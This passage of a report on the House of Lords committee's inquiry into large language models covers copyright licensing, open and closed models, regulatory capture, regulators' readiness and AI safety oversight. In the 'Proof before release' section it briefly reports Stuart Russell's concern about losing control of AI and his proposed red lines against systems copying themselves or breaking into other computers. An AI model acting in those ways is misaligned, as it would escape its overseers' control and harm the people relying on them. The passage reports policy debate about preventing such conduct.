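Conway proposed collective licences, through which one organisation would license many works and share out the money. He also wanted direct deals for owners of large or famous catalogues. But he admitted that nobody yet offered such a collective licence. Elsevier, RELX's academic publisher, had licensed data mining for years, and Google already paid the music industry for song lyrics. Bosher could name one AI company, Musiio, that had sought licences for its training data. These examples show that licensing is possible, but none was on the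 scale of a leading language model.

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, shared Brooks's worry that strict British rules would send training abroad. Harding told him that people could have said the same about any other form of copyright infringement. Camrose answered that AI made copying much faster and moving it overseas much easier. The threat of relocation is credible, but less so for the EU than for the United States, because the EU already let copyright owners opt out and was considering disclosure rules. The threat also has no bearing on whether authors deserve payment.

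Rightsholders also wanted to know which works developers had taken. Conway suggested a searchable register of the works used in training. Ghahramani objected that there is no complete record of who owns what on the web, and Andrulis thought that searches and removal requests would be a massive burden on small firms like his. Mollet replied that a developer who doesn't know what is in its system is hardly acting responsibly. Developers could partly address the problem by listing the pages and datasets they copied and leaving owners to look for their own work, though the list would still miss Andrulis's passage from Harry Potter.

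### From a voluntary code to a "reset"

In 2022 the government announced reforms to the rules on data mining, and the committee urged caution. By the time of the inquiry, ministers wanted developers and rightsholders to agree a voluntary code in talks led by the Intellectual Property Office. Camrose told the committee that he had hoped to have the code by the end of 2023, but that both sides had asked for more time.

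Stowell asked whether the government would formally state how it interpreted the law, as Bosher and Conway wanted. Camrose was reluctant, because a statement that fitted one use might not fit another. But he said that copying without permission generally infringes copyright unless an exception applies, and that he did not believe successful AI depended on infringement. Mollet had thought the two sides were not very far apart. Conway expected the talks to "run aground" unless technology firms first accepted that copyright applied, and wanted legislation as a fallback.

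Conway's forecast proved more accurate. In February 2024 the committee said that some firms were using copyrighted material without permission and "reaping vast financial rewards". It called on the government to resolve the dispute definitively, with new legislation if needed, rather than wait a decade for the courts. It also wanted rightsholders to be able to check whether developers had used their work, and it recommended public investment in large, high-quality datasets to encourage firms to use licensed material. The committee accepted most of the rightsholders' argument about fairness, but it called the legalities "complex" and did not adopt their claim that the law was already clear.

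The government replied in May. Conway's association complained that the response contained no "tangible commitments" to protect the creative industries, as reported in The Bookseller's *PA boss slams government response to Lords AI report*. Stowell wrote back that the government's record on copyright was "inadequate and deteriorating", according to Wiggin's *Generative AI and LLMs*. She also said that a few large publishers might get licensing deals while many smaller outlets lost out, in a passage quoted in Computing's *House of Lords Committee slams government inaction on LLM copyright misuse*.

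The courts have not settled the matter either. Camrose had pointed to the case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, Brooks's employer. The High Court gave judgment in November 2025, but it did not decide whether training in the UK infringes copyright, because Getty had dropped that claim during the trial.

Ministers in the next government proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out, similar to what developers had wanted, but later backed away from it. In evidence to the committee, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, said that stating a preference for reform had been a "mistake", and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, spoke of a "genuine reset moment" (quoted in *Lords warn UK risks sacrificing creative sector for uncertain AI gains*, 2026). The committee, now under Baroness Keeley, published a second report on 6 March 2026. It urged ministers to reject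 a broad exception for commercial mining, require developers to disclose their training data and help a licensing market to develop (summarised in PPC Land, *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze*, 2026).

The arguments had changed little since 2023. In a response carried by Wired-Gov, the trade body techUK warned that clearer rules in the US, Japan and Singapore were attracting AI training. Publishers welcomed the report. In the News Media Association's *NMA Welcomes Lords Select Committee Report On AI And Copyright* (2026), its chief executive said that the government had abandoned the opt-out plan and that AI companies had begun to license journalism. Licensing had therefore begun without the new law that the committee asked for in 2024, though this does not show that the smaller outlets Stowell mentioned were getting a share.

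### Open and closed models

Ghahramani linked the disputes over copyright and open models, saying that creators would be harder to protect if developers released every model for download, because people could do whatever they liked with the copies. His point is sound, although Google has a commercial interest in closed models, because a company that can withdraw a model from its own servers cannot recall copies that thousands of people have saved.

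Openness is a matter of degree. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai told the committee that a developer can publish any combination of a model's weights, training data, training method and tests. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, said that openness is not the same as access, since many researchers lack the computers to run a large model. John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, wanted information that would help him judge a risk, such as whether the training data matched the setting in which people would use the model. He did not want to look at 2 billion weights, because he would learn nothing from them.

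Ian Hogarth of the Frontier AI Taskforce, who spoke at the first hearing, gave the most balanced account. He said that outsiders did not know what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, which made it hard to check for bias or for use of other people's work. He said closed models also strengthen the leading firm, because the firm with the best model attracts the customers and capital to build the next one. He added that a government that wanted to use a closed model on sensitive taxpayer data might have to send that data to a foreign company.

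Hogarth was just as wary of open models. Criminals had already adapted open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. A closed system gives a government "something closer to an off switch", while releasing an open one may be irreversible. Openness can also speed up the whole field when safety research is already behind. He noted that scientists do not openly share research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also thought companies gave models away for competitive reasons. Google had developed Android partly to catch up with Apple, and a firm can damage a rival by giving away the product the rival sells.

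Brooks agreed with much of this but thought the country could have both open and closed models. With an open model, a hospital could inspect the system before using it, keep patients' data in-house and avoid dependence on a company overseas. He accepted that responsibility becomes less clear when one firm trains a model, another adapts it and a third builds the chatbot. He proposed that developers test powerful models before release, regulators set standards for sensitive uses, and online platforms look for harmful content.

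Draief argued that open models are safer because more people can find and fix their faults. But Adriano Koshiyama, whose company Holistic AI audits AI systems, said academics had repeatedly found racial and gender bias in facial recognition software that anyone could download, yet nobody had fixed the bias and people were still using the software. Publishing a system doesn't make anyone responsible for repairing it. Koshiyama pointed out that a company selling a closed system can at least accept liability, though that helps only if it has tested the system properly.

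### Licences and regulatory capture

Lawrence warned the first hearing of a "very serious danger of regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules meant to govern them to their own advantage. He said Google had once used open-source software to compete with Microsoft, and big technology companies now wanted closed systems so that newcomers could not disrupt them in the same way. He also rejected the view, which he attributed to Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, that the only way forward was to back large technology firms, calling it "autocracy by the back door".

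The dispute between Microsoft and Meta shows how this could happen without bad faith. Larter wanted the government to license developers of the most capable future models and the operators of the data centres that run them. Sherman objected that only large companies could cope with prior approval. He preferred that developers assess their own models against agreed standards and keep records for a regulator to inspect, which Harding compared to company audits. Each position suited the firm that held it, since Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI's closed models and sold computing power, while Meta had released its Llama models for others to build on.

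Microsoft's and Meta's arguments served their own interests but could still be right, and the two companies were closer than they first seemed. Larter said Microsoft supported open source but might not want it for the most dangerous future models. Sherman said Meta was "not dogmatic" and had itself withheld a system for generating voices. The practical disagreement was over who should decide which models to release openly, and at what cost. The effect of testing on competition depends largely on who pays for it. Draief feared that expensive tests would leave the market to the few firms that could afford them, while McDermid thought published results could increase competition, as crash-test ratings do for cars.

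Camrose told the committee that the government would have failed if the winners in AI were the same companies that had won before. He was undecided about open models. He would favour them if he could freeze the technology as it stood in 2023, but he feared what people might do with much more powerful models.

The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing" and asked for better governance and transparency in the technology department and the AI Safety Institute. It also said the government must make market competition an explicit objective of AI policy. Brooks had proposed almost the same thing in September, but he had asked for "open innovation and competition", and the committee left out open innovation. The omission was sensible, because competition can benefit customers whichever kind of model succeeds, while a commitment to openness would have favoured companies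 like his. The committee also asked for a quick review of the security implications of open models, and for rules for them that did not stifle competition.

The committee thought it highly likely that increasingly capable open models would spread. In September Brooks had told the first hearing that the most powerful open language model, released the week before with money from the government of Abu Dhabi, rivalled GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Citing evidence from the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the committee also warned about giving up commercial advantage to states that did not share British values. Chinese companies have since released open models, including DeepSeek's R1. A British organisation that wants the independence Brooks described can run such a model on its own computers, but it will still depend on a foreign developer for the next version.

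## What regulators and ministers were asked about their readiness

The AI White Paper left existing regulators to control language models, and the committee wanted to know whether they could manage it. On 14 September 2023, two days after the first hearing, Baroness Stowell wrote to ten of them to ask how they were preparing. Together they oversaw communications, competition, personal data, equality, banks, financial conduct, medicines, exams, advertising and solicitors. All ten replied in October, according to UK Parliament's list of the correspondence. The committee published the letters on 15 November, six days before it questioned four of the regulators in person.

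Lord Griffiths of Burry Port found that the replies varied greatly in mood and that Ofcom was "pretty glum" about potential harms. The ten replies covered only a small share of Britain's regulators. Katherine Holden of the trade body techUK told the committee that there were more than 95, and that some had not yet thought about AI at all.

### The regulators' hearing

UK Parliament's transcript for 21 November records that the Bishop of Leeds began by asking how regulators could say both that they could not foresee where the technology was going and that their existing powers were adequate for it. Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom saw no contradiction. He said the Online Safety Act makes platforms assess risks and put safeguards in place beforehand, so Ofcom does not have to wait for something to go wrong. Stephen Almond of the Information Commissioner's Office said data protection law applies whatever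 the technology, and that the government could close particular gaps, such as copyright, without redesigning the whole system. These answers work for online platforms and personal data, but not for harms that no regulator has a duty to deal with.

The witnesses on the panel differed more over funding than over law. Ofcom can set its own salaries, and while preparing for the Online Safety Act it had hired data scientists from technology companies and universities. Teh thought Ofcom was in "a pretty good place". Anna Boaden of the Equality and Human Rights Commission said her organisation's budget had not risen for ten years, a real-terms cut of about 30%. She expected the cost of going to court over AI to far exceed what the commission could afford. She also pointed out that people who complain of discrimination have to prove it, which is hard when even the developers may not understand the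 algorithm. Such complainants are the most likely to need the commission's help.

In October Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had said that perhaps five or six regulators, particularly the digital ones, were well placed to get the information they needed, and that dozens of others were not. The confident answers therefore came from some of the country's best-equipped regulators, and Boaden's answer was probably more typical.

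Stowell noticed that even the Competition and Markets Authority sounded more confident in person than on paper. The authority had written in its letter that its ability to interrogate AI systems was limited, particularly when testing algorithms. Hayley Fletcher, a last-minute stand-in as witness, replied that competition and consumer law applied to every firm in the supply chain. She accepted some limitations but thought the authority had so far had the tools it needed. Both statements can be true, because a regulator may have authority over a company and still be unable to find out what its model does.

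Baroness Harding asked about a case in which a firm builds a language model into an app and the model harms children who use the app. Teh thought the Online Safety Act would apply mainly to the firm offering the app, and that the model developer's liability would depend on the service. Almond said data protection law assigns responsibility separately for each use of personal data. A developer is responsible for the data it trains on and a customer for the data it later enters, though he did not claim this was straightforward. Harding said it looked complicated for the model's developer and would be at least as hard for a small app company, which could be liable for a model it could not inspect.

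### Gaps in the White Paper

Most witnesses at the two hearings on 17 October liked the idea of regulating AI according to its use. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute said that a model that writes poetry poses different risks from one that recommends medical treatment. In UK Parliament's transcript of the academic panel, Wendy Hall, who co-chaired the government's 2017 review of AI, said the White Paper's principles still held after ChatGPT arrived. But she thought ChatGPT had increased the need for regulation, and asked who would coordinate the regulators. She was open to having a specialist agency do it.

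Muffy Calder of Glasgow University wanted the government to separate new risks from old ones that AI had amplified. Students had always been able to buy essays, she said, but few paid for them. Now AI provided the service for free, and cheating was "rampant". Honest students had also begun to worry about being accused of it, a risk she had not thought of before.

According to UK Parliament's transcript of the policy panel, Birtwistle said Britain had no regulator for recruitment or employment, and none for the way central government administers benefits and tax. He said most regulators also had no power over the companies that develop models. The medicines regulator did, but only within its own field. It could tell a developer to remove bias from a model used in a medical device, but could not make the developer do the same for other customers. Birtwistle also doubted the proposed duty on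 regulators to have regard to the five principles. Some regulators had told him privately that it might not change their decisions, and he suggested requiring regulators to report to Parliament.

Ostmann gave the example of a bank whose customer service chatbot runs on ChatGPT. The bank remains responsible for the chatbot, but it may struggle to check the model if the developer won't explain how it was made. He suggested a central register of models and a common reporting system, so that dozens of regulators would not have to ask each company for the same information. Holden said techUK's members thought many regulators already had enough power and mainly lacked capacity. TechUK's members include companies that new powers would affect. She wanted a detailed review before regulators got more power, but she agreed with Birtwistle that the work would need tens of millions of pounds a year.

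Witnesses also discussed where to put the White Paper's central functions. Holden wanted them to be independent of ministers and to report almost directly to Parliament, so that an election would not interrupt their work. Ostmann said regulators had told the Turing Institute much the same. A month later Almond argued for keeping the team that monitored risks in or close to government, where it could persuade ministers to close gaps in the law. His argument is strong for advice on legislation but weaker for training and technical support, which regulators need whoever is in office.

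### Proof before release

Stuart Russell, who feared that people could lose control of more advanced AI, wanted a much stricter system. In UK Parliament's transcript for 19 September, he compared AI with nuclear power, where a company must satisfy the regulator before building a plant that its design is extremely unlikely to fail, for example only once in 10 million years. He would ask AI developers for similar guarantees, such as proof that a system will not copy itself, though he did not think they could provide that proof. He did not think this justified relaxing the rule, because he believed regulators should decide what safety requires and developers should work out how to achieve it.

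Russell agreed with Harding that medicines were a fair comparison, and he added aircraft, because the authorities can ground a dangerous model of aircraft. He proposed "red lines" that included a system copying itself, breaking into another computer, revealing national secrets or advising terrorists on biological weapons. A system that crossed one in testing would be disqualified, and one that did so after release would be recalled immediately. Nobody can recall an open model, so for open models Russell's scheme would depend almost entirely on the tests before release.

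Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group said the first step was to carry out the White Paper. Regulators and security agencies, he said, were already active and knew their own sectors. If that approach proved inadequate, he thought governments should discuss when to start treating AI as an offensive capability rather than a product, as they do with technologies covered by treaties and export controls. Russell, by contrast, would not let developers release a system until they had shown it was safe. Phil Blunsom of Cohere was concerned that experts were too scarce for every regulator to hire its own, and suggested a central body that would lend them out.

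John McDermid, the York safety engineer, explained that other industries use a "safety case", in which engineers argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The use has to be specific because a model that gives good advice on sepsis in adults, for example, may give bad advice on a children's ward. According to UK Parliament's transcript for 8 November, McDermid said most of the unsafe systems he had seen were bad ideas from the start, so engineers should assess the concept before anyone builds it. They should then make sure that no single fault can cause a disaster, often by having different components do the same job and comparing the results.

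Engineers also need to find out why a system failed. When Britain's air traffic control system shut down in 2014, its designers found the bug in 45 minutes because they had built the software to be analysable. McDermid said that nobody knew how to do this with language models, and that their behaviour was too complex for testing alone to give confidence. He thought engineers could compare the outputs of several AI systems, but few had explored the idea. It would help only if the systems made different mistakes, which is doubtful when developers train them on much of the same text.

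McDermid advised regulators to base the timing of their checks on the potential harm. They could let a company release a product and monitor it if faults would be easy to detect and correct, but they should require approval before release if people could die. This is a more practical starting point than requiring the same proof of safety for a shopping assistant as for an autopilot. But it doesn't resolve Russell's concern about general models, because a developer can't make a safety case for every use that customers might find.

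Adriano Koshiyama of Holistic AI, who had audited AI for housing associations, police services and recruiters, described a method that worked for all of them. The auditor estimates the risk of using a system without safeguards, tests it, adds controls where necessary and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Koshiyama said it was fairly easy to choose what to measure and much harder to agree how bad a result could be and still be acceptable. New York City already required employers to have recruitment software audited for bias, and American standards gave auditors a threshold to use, but he said people in Britain would first have to argue about what the threshold should be.

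### The EU, the US and China

Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School defended the EU's decision to write a general AI law while the technology was still changing. In UK Parliament's transcript for 24 October, she said that legislators regulate aircraft safety without knowing how to build planes, and that delay would entrench the leading firms. She was more worried about enforcement, saying that the EU's data protection law had burdened small companies disproportionately and overwhelmed some national authorities, including Ireland's. She also thought Britain had limited freedom to set different rules, because British developers that wanted European customers would have to follow the EU's rules and would not want to train a second model for use at home.

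Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University described an American system that resembled the White Paper's design. A consumer finance agency dealt with unfair lending, the Federal Trade Commission with deception, and an employment commission with biased hiring. He preferred strengthening these agencies to creating a new one for AI. But some of them could not access companies' models or data, and he wanted the law to give them that power. Britain's competition authority had described a similar weakness in its letter to the committee.

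China had moved fastest. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on political risk, said its regulators had published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, softened them after hearing from companies and academics, and brought them into force on 15 August. Standards for checking training data and testing outputs soon followed. The regulator in charge was mainly concerned with controlling content. Britain could have issued temporary rules and revised them as it learned, without copying China's censorship. That would have been a middle course between the EU's comprehensive law and Britain's decision to wait.

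### The Taskforce and its chair's investments

The Frontier AI Taskforce was the government's quickest attempt to build its own expertise. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told the first hearing that when he arrived at DSIT, the technology department, he found one researcher with a machine learning background, who had left a PhD to advise the secretary of state. Eleven weeks later, according to UK Parliament's transcript, he had ten specialists and a budget of £100 million. He was competing with private employers who offered ten times the pay. He wanted the government to test leading models itself, so that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework".

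Harding pointed out that Hogarth's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Its members included two prominent AI researchers, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser. Hogarth said it also had a practising family doctor, and called the narrow focus "a sequencing challenge". He had started with cyber and biological attacks because mistakes there could be so serious, and planned to add other expertise later. Harding still thought Hogarth was building a team from a single discipline. Hogarth's order of work made sense for testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but those tests would not help a council or a benefits office decide whether to rely on a model.

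Neil Lawrence said he felt "a little annoyed" to hear that the government lacked expertise, because he had been advising it for seven years. He noted that £100 million was small compared with the roughly £7 billion that UK Research and Innovation spends each year. He also warned that a specialist group at the centre of an organisation absorbs new technology quickly but struggles to spread what it learns. This was a serious problem for a policy that relied on dozens of separate regulators. Hall did not want the Taskforce to take on more subjects. She wanted the government to bring back something like the AI Council, the independent advisory body on which she and Lawrence had served until ministers disbanded it in 2023.

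Hogarth had been an active investor in AI companies, and Stowell asked how he was managing the conflict of interest. He said he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior official, had reviewed all his investments and agreed on measures that included selling some. This had been expensive, and the job was unpaid. Stowell suggested that publishing the arrangements would protect him. Hogarth welcomed scrutiny but saw reasons to wait until the sales were complete.

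Stowell wrote to Munby on 22 September. DSIT replied on 19 October and declined to publish the measures it had agreed with Hogarth. There is a reasonable case for keeping such a list private, but only until the person has finished selling their shares, because buyers might take advantage of it. Without publication, the public had to take the department's word that it had dealt with the conflict of interest. None of the evidence suggested that Hogarth had acted improperly. In its report, the committee asked for more openness about senior AI appointments, including a public statement within six months that the agreed measures were complete.

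### What the minister conceded

On 28 November the committee questioned Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and then Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, with two of his officials. Stowell asked Camrose whether the government had shifted from promoting AI to worrying about its safety. According to UK Parliament's transcript, he first called this a false dichotomy, then acknowledged the shift and said the White Paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety. The committee concluded that this shift had since gone too far. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) summarised its finding that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety.

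The budgets support that finding. By then the Taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, and Camrose said it would receive about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total. Harding asked what the government was spending on the central risk function, the team meant to spot gaps between regulators. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official responsible for AI regulation, did not know. She said the team was working towards a register of AI risks, due about a year after the White Paper. The government's policy depended on the central functions, but eight months after publishing it, she said, DSIT was still setting up the part that would support regulators.

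Camrose also rejected a suggestion that ministers had disbanded the AI Council because it failed to warn them about language models. Hall had told the committee that the council did write to a minister about them. Camrose said it would be unfair to call the council a failure and regretted that anyone had that impression. He said its members' terms had ended and a body that met quarterly was too slow. The government would consult a pool of experts instead. Hall had expected to be in that pool, but in October she said she had heard nothing about it since the summer.

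The Bishop of Leeds asked what would happen to a company that refused to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose said the company might be breaking an existing rule, and if not, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed a new one. Greenhalgh argued that voluntary agreements let the institute start work without waiting for Parliament. That was an advantage, but a company that broke no existing law could refuse without penalty. No Chinese company had signed up. Camrose expected binding requirements to come "inevitably" at some point, but he gave no date.

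Camrose and his officials promised to send several answers in writing, including details of the budgets. He wrote to Stowell on 8 December, she wrote to him four days later, and he wrote again on 16 January 2024, just over two weeks before the committee published its report.

### Changes since the inquiry

In February 2024, days after the report came out, the government announced £10 million to help regulators develop their AI skills. This was a single sum for all of them, whereas Birtwistle and Holden had spoken of tens of millions a year. A year later ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Hogarth had told Harding that broader expertise would follow once the security work was under way.

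The Labour government elected in July 2024 said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. By December 2026 Parliament had not passed a general AI law, and existing regulators remained responsible for most uses of AI. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission appeared again before a parliamentary committee on 4 February 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked them how they were regulating AI (transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026).
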